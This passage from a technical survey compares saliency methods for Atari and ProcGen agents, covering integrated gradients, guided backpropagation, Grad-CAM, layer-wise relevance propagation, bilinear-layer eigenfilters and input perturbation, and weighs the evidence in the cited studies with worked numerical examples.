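The plain gradient correctly indicates that filling the gap at the tunnel would lower the value. Integrated gradients indicates this only if the brick is present in the baseline, and with that baseline it misses the saturated pixel.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for object recognition because it signifies that no objects are present, and they advise checking that the network's output on the baseline is near zero. Neither reason applies to Breakout, where a black screen looks like a wall with every brick gone and the agent's value for it need not be near zero.

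A frame with the full wall would be a better baseline for studying the tunnel. But if the ball and paddle are in the same place in both frames, they score zero, because only the bricks differ. With a white baseline, white pixels score zero instead of black ones. Sundararajan and colleagues also mention an image of pure noise, which, like a black image, contains no objects, though they expect black to give cleaner pictures.

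Researchers can also average the scores over many baselines, such as frames from recorded games. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the matching form of completeness, in which the scores add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines. A gap in the wall then gets a score from every recorded frame in which the brick is still there. However, the images along the path are still unrealistic. For example, the image halfway between two Breakout frames shows two balls at half brightness. Because the scores explain the difference in output between the frame and the baseline, a map from integrated gradients is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which baseline they used.

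### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal travelling back through a ReLU unit continues if the unit was active on the way forward and stops otherwise. Guided backpropagation also stops it if the signal is negative. With $z$ for the unit's input and $R$ for the signal that reaches it from above, the unit passes on

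$$R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as a combination of backpropagation, which applies the first condition, and an earlier method of Zeiler and Fergus, which applies the second. A pixel stands out only if some path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains. A map costs one backward pass.

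The result of guided backpropagation is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. For example, suppose a pixel $x > 0$ feeds two units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is $h_1 - h_2$. The output is always zero, so the pixel has no effect and its gradient is zero. Guided backpropagation keeps the $+1$ that returns through $h_1$ but discards the $-1$ that returns through $h_2$, so it gives the pixel a score of 1. The map can still contain negative scores, because there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels.

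Discarding the negative signals also removes much of what distinguishes one output from another. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph containing both. If the same holds for a game agent, its maps for "left" and "right" will look alike, so choosing the output carefully will make little visible difference.

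### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues designed to separate the classes, stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of outputs that shows where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the chosen output $y$ over the $Z$ positions in each grid:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

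It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap is bright where filters with a positive average gradient for the output are active. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The researcher chooses the layer, usually the last convolutional one, and whether to keep the final ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of a class, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted other classes too.

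The heatmap is coarse. In the network of Wang and colleagues, the filter sizes and strides reduce an 84-by-84 screen to a 7-by-7 grid in the last convolutional layer, so each cell covers 12 by 12 pixels, an area much larger than the ball in Pong. The first layer also mixes the four stacked frames, so a single heatmap represents all of them.

Averaging the gradients over positions causes a more serious problem for agents. An image classifier should recognize a dog wherever it appears in a photograph, but an agent may have to move in opposite directions depending on whether the ball is on the left or the right. Suppose a filter detects the ball on a grid with two cells, and the logit for "left" is $A_{\text{left}} - A_{\text{right}}$. The two gradients are $+1$ and $-1$, so their average is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank, although the ball's position alone determines the move. Real networks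 have many filters, and the gradients will rarely cancel completely, but averaging still discards the differences between positions that the choice of direction depends on.

### How gradient maps have fared on Atari agents

Researchers have mostly used gradient maps to come up with ideas about agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps in this field as primarily an exploratory tool and notes a lack of quantitative analysis. But Atrey and colleagues found that 11 of 90 papers citing the main saliency methods, gradient-based or not, used the maps as evidence, for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour.

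For their Enduro maps, Wang and colleagues computed $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ for the state value and $|\nabla_s A(s, \hat a)|$ for the advantage of the best action $\hat a$, then overlaid the scores on the frames in red. The value map highlights the road and the advantage map highlights the car ahead, which agrees with what the network's value and advantage streams were built to compute. However, the paper shows only two moments of play, too few to establish how the network behaves in general.

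Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had less success with the gradient of the chosen action's Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man. When the agent moved right, the map showed only a vague region, and they could not tell which objects had led to the move. They then tried masking whole objects. Some of the vagueness may come from using the Q-value, which mostly reflects how well the game is going.

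Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied Grad-CAM to the action logits of actor-critic agents. They replaced the final ReLU with a smoother function that lets some negative values through. In Pong, they compared a fully trained agent, which won every game 21–0, with one trained on only 500,000 frames. The weaker agent followed the ball up and down while its heatmap highlighted the ball. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the agents fired all their torpedoes at the start of each level. In 219 of 300 frames with the torpedoes unused, an agent chose an action that fires one. The map highlighted the torpedo display in the other frames too, so the highlight did not indicate whether the agent would fire.

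Some of their maps made little sense. One Pong map highlighted the whole field except the ball, and some Seaquest maps looked random. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been indifferent between actions in the random cases. Grad-CAM's averaging could also explain the results, at least for Pong. If the filters that detect the ball have a negative average weight, the ball will be the darkest spot on the map even when the agent depends on it. Weitkamp and colleagues chose the frames by hand and ran no quantitative test, so we can't tell from the maps which explanation is right.

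Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six methods on several agents in Breakout and Seaquest. They judged the maps by eye, mainly by whether a highlight persisted over most frames of a video. Plain gradients were too noisy to be very useful. Guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps and picked out most of the objects. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer, contrary to the usual advice, but even there its maps were often inverted, with dark objects on a bright background. It also missed Seaquest's oxygen bar and the area at the top of the Breakout screen where the ball breaks through.

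Conclusions about whether a Seaquest agent has learned what the oxygen bar means can depend on the method used to compute the map. Weitkamp and colleagues' agent never learned to surface for air. Their Grad-CAM map was dark on the bar, and they took this as a sign that the agent had not connected the bar with dying. Rosynski and colleagues' agent never learned to surface either, but guided backpropagation on its state-value stream highlighted the bar, and they concluded that the agent had made the connection but had not learned how to respond. The agents and the outputs being explained differed, so both conclusions could be right. But Rosynski and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM failed to highlight the bar in agents where guided backpropagation did, so a dark bar in a Grad-CAM map is weak evidence that an agent ignores it.

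They also looked for signs that Grad-CAM highlights what matters to a particular action, such as the fish that the submarine is about to avoid, and found none. They suspect that averaging over all the feature maps makes the differences too small to see. Losing position within each feature map could have the same effect.

Rosynski and colleagues' best evidence for gradient maps comes from debugging. One agent was scoring 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as well as a comparable agent without faults, but guided backpropagation showed strong and chaotic gradients in its value stream. They traced these to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams. In another network, no gradient reached the input from the output, and the agent began to learn once they replaced the layers where the gradient stopped. In both cases, someone could check the program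 for the suspected fault. From such results, they reject the claim, based on experiments with randomised weights, that guided backpropagation merely detects edges. The results do not fully support this rejection, because a map can reveal a broken connection and still fail to show which fish the agent is avoiding.

### Training an agent with its own gradient maps

A different line of work puts gradient maps into the training process, in the hope that an agent which concentrates on the right pixels will cope better with unfamiliar scenery. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated robots that act from camera images. Their method, SGQN, computes a guided-backpropagation map of the Q-value and turns the highest-scoring pixels into a mask $M$, which is 1 on those pixels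 and 0 elsewhere. It then adds a consistency loss to the training objective:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the loss penalises changes in the network's Q-value when everything outside the mask turns black. A second loss trains the network to predict the mask from a copy of the image blended with a random photograph.

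Bertoin and colleagues trained agents against a fixed background and tested them with videos playing behind the robot. The harder test also replaced the ground and shadows. On that test SGQN scored 748 on average over five tasks, against 468 for the best competing method. They also added each loss separately to soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm on which they built SGQN:

| Training | Original background | Easy video test | Hard video test |
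|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

These large gains are good evidence that the trained agents depend less on the background, but much weaker evidence that the maps were faithful. Mask prediction also exposes the network to images with photographs blended in, which resemble the test images. SODA, an earlier method that trains on the same kind of blended images without saliency maps, scored 836 and 430 on the two tests, slightly more than mask prediction alone.

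The consistency loss raises a different problem because it changes the network to fit the map. If the first masks were poor, training would still push the network to rely on the pixels inside them, and later maps would look more accurate. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good maps at the start. But a mask can help training without being faithful. With a single robot against a fixed background, even a method that only traced edges might select much of the robot's body, and hiding the rest would teach the network to ignore the background.

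*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses masks in a harder setting, where the agent learns from recorded behaviour without rewards and is given its task only afterwards. The method, SRCP, differentiates an estimated Q-value with respect to the image and keeps the pixels with the largest gradients. It then trains the network's image-processing layers to predict, from the masked image, what happens next and which action the agent took. Its average scores were 13 per cent higher than the best earlier method's for a two-legged walker and 33 per cent higher for a four-legged robot, but almost the same for a robot arm. The text reports an 11 per cent gain for a running cheetah, but the paper's averages of 543 and 454 imply about 20 per cent.

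SRCP also changes how the agent chooses actions, so these totals do not isolate the effect of the masks. Sun and colleagues came closer in a further experiment on the walker, where they kept the prediction task on ordinary images and varied only the weight of the masked version. The walker scored 341 at a weight of zero, 439 at 0.5, and 396 at 1. It scored 345 without any prediction task, so on this robot nearly all of the task's benefit came from the masked images.

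It is still unclear whether the masks had to come from gradients. Hiding part of an image is a common way to make a network more robust, and it can help even when the hidden part is random. Neither paper's main experiments include masks of the same size that cover random pixels, or masks that follow the robot's outline. If gradient masks clearly outperformed both, that would suggest they carry information about what the network uses. Even then, testing the maps of an ordinary agent would require changing the highlighted pixels and measuring the agent's response.

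## Computing a map from the weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the input pixels by passing it back layer by layer. It requires the weights and the value of every unit for the frame being explained. A newer approach builds the agent from bilinear layers, whose behaviour a researcher can write down from the weights alone.

### Dividing the output among the pixels

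Take a unit $j$ with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, and suppose LRP has already assigned it a relevance of $R_j$. LRP divides this amount among the unit's inputs, and each input adds up what it receives from all the units it feeds:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $q_{ij}$ measures how much input $i$ contributed to unit $j$. The shares at each unit add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call this conservation. For the pixels $p$ it reads:

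$$\sum_p R_p = F(x)$$

Unlike integrated gradients, LRP divides the whole output and needs no baseline image.

Conservation is compatible with several measures of contribution, and each choice of $q_{ij}$ gives a different rule. The z-rule uses the product $x_i w_{ij}$, whatever its sign. The z⁺-rule keeps the positive products and sets the rest to zero. The more general αβ-rules weight the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtract the negative shares weighted by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The z⁺-rule is the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$.

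Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −2. The contributions are 6 and −2, so the neuron outputs 4. If its relevance is also 4, the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| z⁺-rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |

All three rules conserve the total, but they don't all give the second input the same score. Setting that input to zero would raise the output from 4 to 6, which matches its score of −2 under the z-rule. The z⁺-rule gives it a score of zero, the same as an input that has no effect on the neuron. Conservation is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and even a rule that assigned the whole output to one arbitrary pixel would satisfy it.

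Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that the z-rule gives exactly gradient times input in a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The rule therefore shares that method's weaknesses, including a score of zero for every black pixel. Researchers who use LRP on game agents have mostly chosen the z⁺-rule or a variant of it.

### Relevance maps of Atari agents

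Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to DQN agents, starting from the highest Q-value and summing the scores over the four stacked frames. They used the z⁺-rule in every layer except the lowest, where it would have given the black background no relevance. In that layer they divided each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to the squared weights $w_{ij}^2$, so that black pixels could also receive relevance.

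This choice makes it possible to study the tunnel in Breakout. They trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy after every epoch. A fully trained network then played a game, and they computed maps for every saved copy on the same frames from it. For each object they measured:

$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{relevance in the frame}} \cdot \frac{\text{area of the frame}}{\text{area of the object}}$$

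A value of 1 means the object has average relevance for its size. The ball's relevance rose first, followed a few epochs later by the paddle's. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off at about the 80th. In a smaller network with only one fully connected layer, the tunnel's relevance never became prominent, and that agent returned the ball only about three times in four. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the curves show a strategy emerging.

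The frames were the same throughout, so the changes must come from the networks, but it is less clear that they concern the tunnel itself. The squared-weight rule ignores what the pixels contain, so a first-layer unit spreads its relevance over its patch in the same way on every frame. Each patch is 8 by 8 pixels, while a tunnel one brick wide is only about four pixels across. If a unit received relevance for responding to the neighbouring bricks, some of it would fall on the tunnel. Gradient maps of the same agents gave the tunnel no weight. Lapuschkin and colleagues treat this as evidence against gradient maps, but spillover from the bricks could produce the same disagreement. Painting a brick into the gap and measuring the change in the Q-value would help to show whether the network responds to the tunnel or only to the bricks around it.

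Like other maps of a single Q-value, these maps reflect the expected score more than the next move. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a trained agent's highest and lowest Q-values and found them nearly equal except when a falling ball had reached the height where the agent had to act. The tunnel matters to the expected score, as the critic's map from Greydanus and colleagues also suggested.

The Video Pinball example is easier to check, because anyone can see from the agent's play that it does not use the flippers. The heatmaps never highlighted them, which gave a reason to look at how the agent was scoring. It turned out to be nudging the table so that the ball passed over a switch again and again.

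The z⁺-rule tends to highlight many objects at once. Huber, Schiller and André proposed a more selective variant in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), on the grounds that people prefer explanations that pick out a few causes. Between convolutional layers, their argmax rule passes all of a unit's relevance to the input with the largest product $x_i w_{ij}$. They kept the z⁺-rule for the fully connected layers and for the final step to the pixels, because using the argmax rule throughout would leave only a few isolated dots.

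They also extended LRP to the two-stream network of Wang and colleagues. With $V$ for the state value and $\bar A$ for the chosen action's advantage after subtracting the mean, the advantage stream receives this share of the Q-value:

$$\frac{\max(0,\bar A)}{\max(0,V)+\max(0,\bar A)}$$

If $V$ is 15, its average in Seaquest, and $\bar A$ is 0.1, the advantage stream gets less than one per cent of the relevance. Huber and colleagues tracked the two streams separately and drew them in different colours, so the state value does not hide the advantage.

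In Enduro, the z⁺-rule highlighted all the cars and the edge of the road, while the argmax rule highlighted only the cars ahead of the agent. In Space Invaders, the argmax rule highlighted the outermost aliens, which are the ones the agent can hit, but not the protective obstacles. Huber and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the best strategy may not need the obstacles.

A dark obstacle in an argmax map is poor support for this hypothesis. Suppose two inputs contribute 5.1 and 5.0 to a unit. The argmax rule gives all the relevance to the first and none to the second, although removing either would lower the unit's value by about the same amount. An object can therefore matter to many units and still be dark because it is never the largest contributor. The maps were judged only by eye, and having the network play the game without the obstacles would be a better test.

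Later work has used LRP to make measurements as well as pictures. For instance, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up relevance over whole objects.

### Why the last layers have so little effect

A map that explains why the network chose "left" has to depend on the network's last layers, which compute a value for each action. Sixt and colleagues found that many propagation rules, including the z⁺-rule, produce almost the same map whatever these layers compute.

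Suppose, for example, that each layer has two units. Under the z⁺-rule, the first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second unit passes 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. The explanation of "left" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation of "right" starts with all of it on the second.

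| Layers passed | Explaining "left" | Explaining "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

Each step replaces every unit's relevance with a blend of positive amounts, so the two explanations move closer together. Here the gap shrinks to 30 per cent of its previous size at each layer. Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Software normally rescales a map before displaying it, so the size of the multiple makes no visible difference.

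Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each unit passes 1.5 times its relevance to the unit directly below it and −0.5 times to the other, its shares still add up to one. The explanation for "left" becomes (1.5, −0.5) after one layer and (2.5, −1.5) after two, while the explanation for "right" becomes (−0.5, 1.5) and then (−1.5, 2.5), so the two grow more different. Huber and colleagues list the absence of negative scores as an advantage of their approach, because the map then contains no contradictory evidence. According to Sixt and colleagues' analysis, this absence also makes the maps insensitive to the action.

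The shares depend on the values of the units, so they change with the frame. A z⁺ map can therefore track the ball across the screen convincingly and still look the same for every action.

Sixt and colleagues tested the rules on 200 images with three classifiers. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. Methods with the problem scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods fell into the same two groups when the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, working backwards from the last layer. The researchers also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how closely the results aligned. With the z⁺-rule, the results from even a six-layer network had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction.

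That network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The DQN that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied was about the same size, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, so their Breakout curves may mostly reflect changes in the convolutional layers. This would still be a result about learning, but it would not show that the part of the network that compares actions had come to use the tunnel.

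Sixt and colleagues did not test the argmax rule. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) did, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, by randomising the layers of Pac-Man agents one after another and comparing the maps over 1,000 frames. The maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those of the fully connected layers. The researchers acknowledge that the maps therefore do not distinguish between actions.

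Several rules escape the problem, at some cost:

| Rule | Does it keep the influence of later layers? | Cost or remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | Yes, since it equals gradient times input | Black pixels score zero |
| DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input | Yes | Requires a reference input |
| αβ-rules with large α and β | Yes, if both are large enough | Noisy maps |
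| z-rule in the fully connected layers, αβ-rule in the convolutional ones | Partly | Fine detail does not depend on the output |

DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence for their explanation.

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) tested the mixed scheme in the last row on image classifiers and found that its maps located objects better and discriminated better between classes. Sixt and colleagues agree that the scheme makes the map change with the output, but only coarsely. The fully connected layers can brighten or dim a region, while the pattern inside it stays the same. The scheme did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. It might do better on a DQN, which has far fewer convolutional layers,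 and knowing only the right region would still be useful if the ball and the opponent's paddle were far apart.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, interpret these maps more favourably, arguing that they display the input information the network uses rather than score each pixel's importance. In support, they prove that in a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights, such a map approximately equals the input image. This explains why the maps look sensible and why randomising the weights barely changes them.

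If an untrained network can produce a clear picture of the ball and paddle, the same picture from a trained agent is little evidence of what the agent has learned. Zheng and colleagues note that deleting the highlighted pixels does change classifiers' predictions considerably. A map can pass that test by highlighting the object in the image, but in a game it is often harder to tell which of several visible objects led to the move.

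### Bilinear layers

In a ReLU layer, the set of active units depends on the input, so no single simple formula describes the layer on every frame. LRP and gradients deal with this by analysing one frame at a time. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, instead analysed networks that have no ReLUs. A bilinear layer applies two linear maps $W$ and $V$ to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

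$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Let $w$ and $v$ be the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to one output. That output is:

$$g_a(x) = (w^\top x)(v^\top x) = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x$$

The last expression is a quadratic form, a sum of products of pairs of inputs with fixed coefficients. The matrix $wv^\top$ contains the coefficients. Since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same product, one can average the matrix with its transpose without changing any output. This gives a symmetric matrix $Q$, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $f_i$ of length one, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output then becomes a sum of separate terms:

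$$g_a(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i^\top x)^2$$

Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed weight. The derivation does not depend on the input, so the formula applies to every frame.

Take a layer that multiplies two inputs, $y = x_1x_2$. Here $w = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$, and the symmetric matrix is:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

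Its eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. At the input $(3,1)$ the two terms are:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{3+1}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{3-1}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 = 4 - 1 = 3$$

The positive term grows when the inputs agree, and the negative term subtracts for any difference between them. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give each input 1.5 in this example. These values add up correctly but don't show that either input contributes nothing without the other. In a game, the two inputs might be the presence of a key and of a door.

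Because the terms contain squares, a pattern and its negative produce the same response, which makes eigenvectors harder to interpret. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on handwritten digits and found that the strongest positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most to images of 4s. A negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal strokes in the middle of the image, probably cancels this response to 4s. Reading one eigenvector without the others would therefore give the wrong idea of what the network detects.

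Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The eigenvectors looked cleaner when training included both noise and a penalty on large weights, but the network was no more accurate than one trained with neither.

### Eigenfilters and a maze agent

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, extended the method to convolutional layers. A bilinear convolution slides two filters over the image and multiplies their outputs at each position. If the filters cover $K$ by $K$ positions in $n$ channels, the patch beneath them is a list of $nK^2$ numbers, and the derivation above applies to it. Each eigenvector has the shape of a filter, so they call it an eigenfilter. Sliding an eigenfilter over the layer's input, squaring the result and multiplying by the eigenvalue gives a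 heatmap of the eigenfilter's contribution at each position. The heatmap refers directly to pixels only in the first layer, because each later layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its input.

They built an agent in this way from a simplified version of IMPALA, a standard convolutional network for game agents. They trained it and a ReLU version on the easy setting of Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball, four games from ProcGen, a collection with procedurally generated levels. The bilinear agent matched and sometimes exceeded the ReLU agent's returns, but its predictions of future reward were less accurate, explaining less of the variance.

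In Maze, the agent is a mouse that must find a piece of cheese. To look for a representation of the cheese inside the network, Oozeer and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the values in a hidden layer. They used 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8, 14) and 2,000 without cheese. Probes on most layers had F1 scores of 99 to 100 per cent, meaning they rarely missed cheese or detected it when there was none.

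This is not surprising, since the cheese is visible on the screen and the probe after the first convolution already scored 99.88. Probes on the direct outputs of the bilinear convolutions in the residual blocks scored between 0 and about 69. Each of these blocks adds its output to an unchanged copy of its input, so the copy may carry much of the information about the cheese. The mazes without cheese are also unusual for an agent that trained with one piece in every maze. Because the task never required distinguishing cheese at (8, 14) from cheese elsewhere, a probe on the later layers could succeed by detecting any cheese.

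A probe has one weight for each channel at each position. To connect the probe to the eigenfilters, Oozeer and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split these weights into components, each pairing a pattern over channels with a pattern over positions. The largest component explained 30 per cent of the variance, and 16 components were needed to explain 90 per cent. They then computed the preceding bilinear layer's eigenfilters for the largest component's channel pattern.

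The strongest positive eigenfilter responded to various parts of the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The strongest negative eigenfilter reduced the response to the other parts but not to the cheese. Together they act as a cheese detector, at least in the examples shown, but they account for only the largest of the 16 components.

### What the ablations establish

An ablation switches off part of a network to find out what depends on it. Oozeer and colleagues ran several on the maze agent, including one that kept only the strongest eigenfilters of each output channel in the last bilinear convolution. Keeping two per channel restored full performance. They then did the same in all the convolutional layers at once. The agent failed with no eigenfilters, solved the mazes slowly with one per channel, and recovered fully with two.

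The result with two eigenfilters follows from the algebra and would hold for any bilinear convolution. The matrix for a single channel comes from just two filters, $w$ and $v$, and its only eigenvalues that can differ from zero are:

$$\lambda_\pm = \frac{w^\top v \pm \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}{2}$$

For $y = x_1x_2$ this gives $\pm\tfrac12$, as before. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel therefore keeps the entire layer. Oozeer and colleagues found only two nonzero eigenvalues in these spectra, and they call the separate channels an uninformative basis for that reason. Finding two eigenvalues is a useful check on the code, but it does not indicate that the agent's computation is simple.

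The result for the actions is more informative because an action's logit combines many outputs of the last bilinear layer, so its matrix can have many eigenvalues. Oozeer and colleagues found many that were relevant, yet the agent solved nearly all mazes when they kept only the top eigenvector for each action. This suggests that a small part of the layer is enough for the task.

However, solving a maze is a lenient test, because the agent can take wrong turns and still succeed. Oozeer and colleagues ran the convolutional ablations on 20 mazes with a limit of 200 steps. The agent still solved the mazes when they removed the last bilinear convolution, though it took more steps. Testing whether the simplified agent makes the same decisions as the original would require comparing their moves frame by frame.

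None of these experiments tests the cheese detector. Oozeer and colleagues describe their method as a way to validate probes causally, but they do not report removing the eigenfilters that feed the cheese probe and checking whether the mouse still finds the cheese. Earlier work on an ordinary maze network changed channels that track the cheese and observed where the mouse went. A convincing test here would compare the effect of removing the cheese eigenfilters with that of removing equally strong eigenfilters unrelated to the cheese.

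### Is attribution only correlational?

Oozeer and colleagues motivate bilinear layers by arguing that attribution and probing "provide only correlational insights and coarse causal control". The claim that the insights are only correlational is fair for probes, because a probe learns from many frames whatever predicts the cheese, and the agent may not use it. The claim is wrong for gradients and blurring, which both measure the effect of changing pixels.

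Those effects alone do not support a claim about the cheese as an object in the game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists causal misinterpretation among the common failures of attribution, and describes it as seeking a causal answer from a method that does not provide one. A z⁺ map, by contrast, is neither a correlation across frames nor the effect of any stated change, so "correlational" does not describe its weakness well either.

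An eigendecomposition rewrites a layer exactly, so we can calculate the layer's response to any input, including inputs that never occur. But a large eigenvalue does not guarantee a large effect. For example, the two eigenvalues of $y = x_1x_2$ are equal in magnitude, but if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, the negative term would always be zero. We need frames from the game to find out which terms matter in play.

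Oozeer and colleagues themselves report significant challenges in interpreting the eigenvectors without data, and the examples that activated an eigenvector most strongly tended to be uninformative. They call the results on the maze agent preliminary. The second part of their complaint, about control, is more convincing, because a heatmap does not show which weights to change, whereas an eigenfilter is a specific part of the network that an experimenter can remove.

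### Beyond one bilinear layer

The method requires an agent with bilinear layers, which existing agents rarely have. Language models rarely have them either. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that related layers with a nonlinearity are still the default, so a bilinear version has to be trained from scratch. Training from scratch may be avoidable. Pearce and colleagues give evidence that further training on little data can make an existing language model bilinear. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) instead derives a polynomial from the original network without changing it. Since a ReLU is not a polynomial, the result can only approximate a ReLU network, and someone would have to check that it chooses the same moves.

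Deep networks are harder to analyze because the quadratic form describes one layer at a time. Feeding one bilinear layer into another gives products of four inputs, and each further layer doubles the number of inputs per product. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer network by treating each eigenvector of the upper layer as an output of the lower one and decomposing again. With 300 dimensions per layer, this gives up to 90,000 eigenvectors for each output, and the number grows exponentially with depth. The maze agent has six bilinear convolutions in its residual blocks, followed by a bilinear fully connected layer. It also contains max-pooling, which the formula does not cover.

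*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) makes some progress on analyzing deep networks built entirely from bilinear layers. The full table of coefficients for such a network can be too large to store, but it splits into smaller tables, one per layer, which are enough to compute some properties of the whole network. The paper also reports that bilinear language models perform comparably to standard ones. If the same approach worked for a game agent without max-pooling, it could connect the pixels to the logits exactly, though a person would still have to interpret the many terms in between.

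## Computing a map by altering the input

A perturbation map needs neither gradients nor weights. The researcher alters one region of the frame, runs the network again and records how far the chosen output moved, then repeats this for every region. With $F$ for the output, $x$ for the original frame and $x^{(r)}$ for the frame with region $r$ altered, the score is

$$S(r) = F(x) - F(x^{(r)})$$

or the square of this difference. Unlike a gradient, it measures the response to a large change. But it is the effect of exchanging the region's contents for something else, so it depends on the replacement as well as on what was there before.

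### What to put in place of the pixels

| Replacement | What the network receives | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | A flat square with sharp edges | It may look like a new object |
| Black patch | On a black background, empty space | A wall may appear to have a hole |
| Blur | A faint smear | Large objects survive almost intact |
| Noise | Random speckle | No game frame looks like this |
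| Background colour over one object | The same scene without the object | The absence may mean something in the game |
| Pixels from another frame | A realistic object in another place | The combination may be impossible |

Setting pixels to zero also means choosing a replacement. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying a preprocessed image by a mask implicitly uses a constant baseline image, in whatever colour the software stores as zero.

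### Blurring one spot at a time

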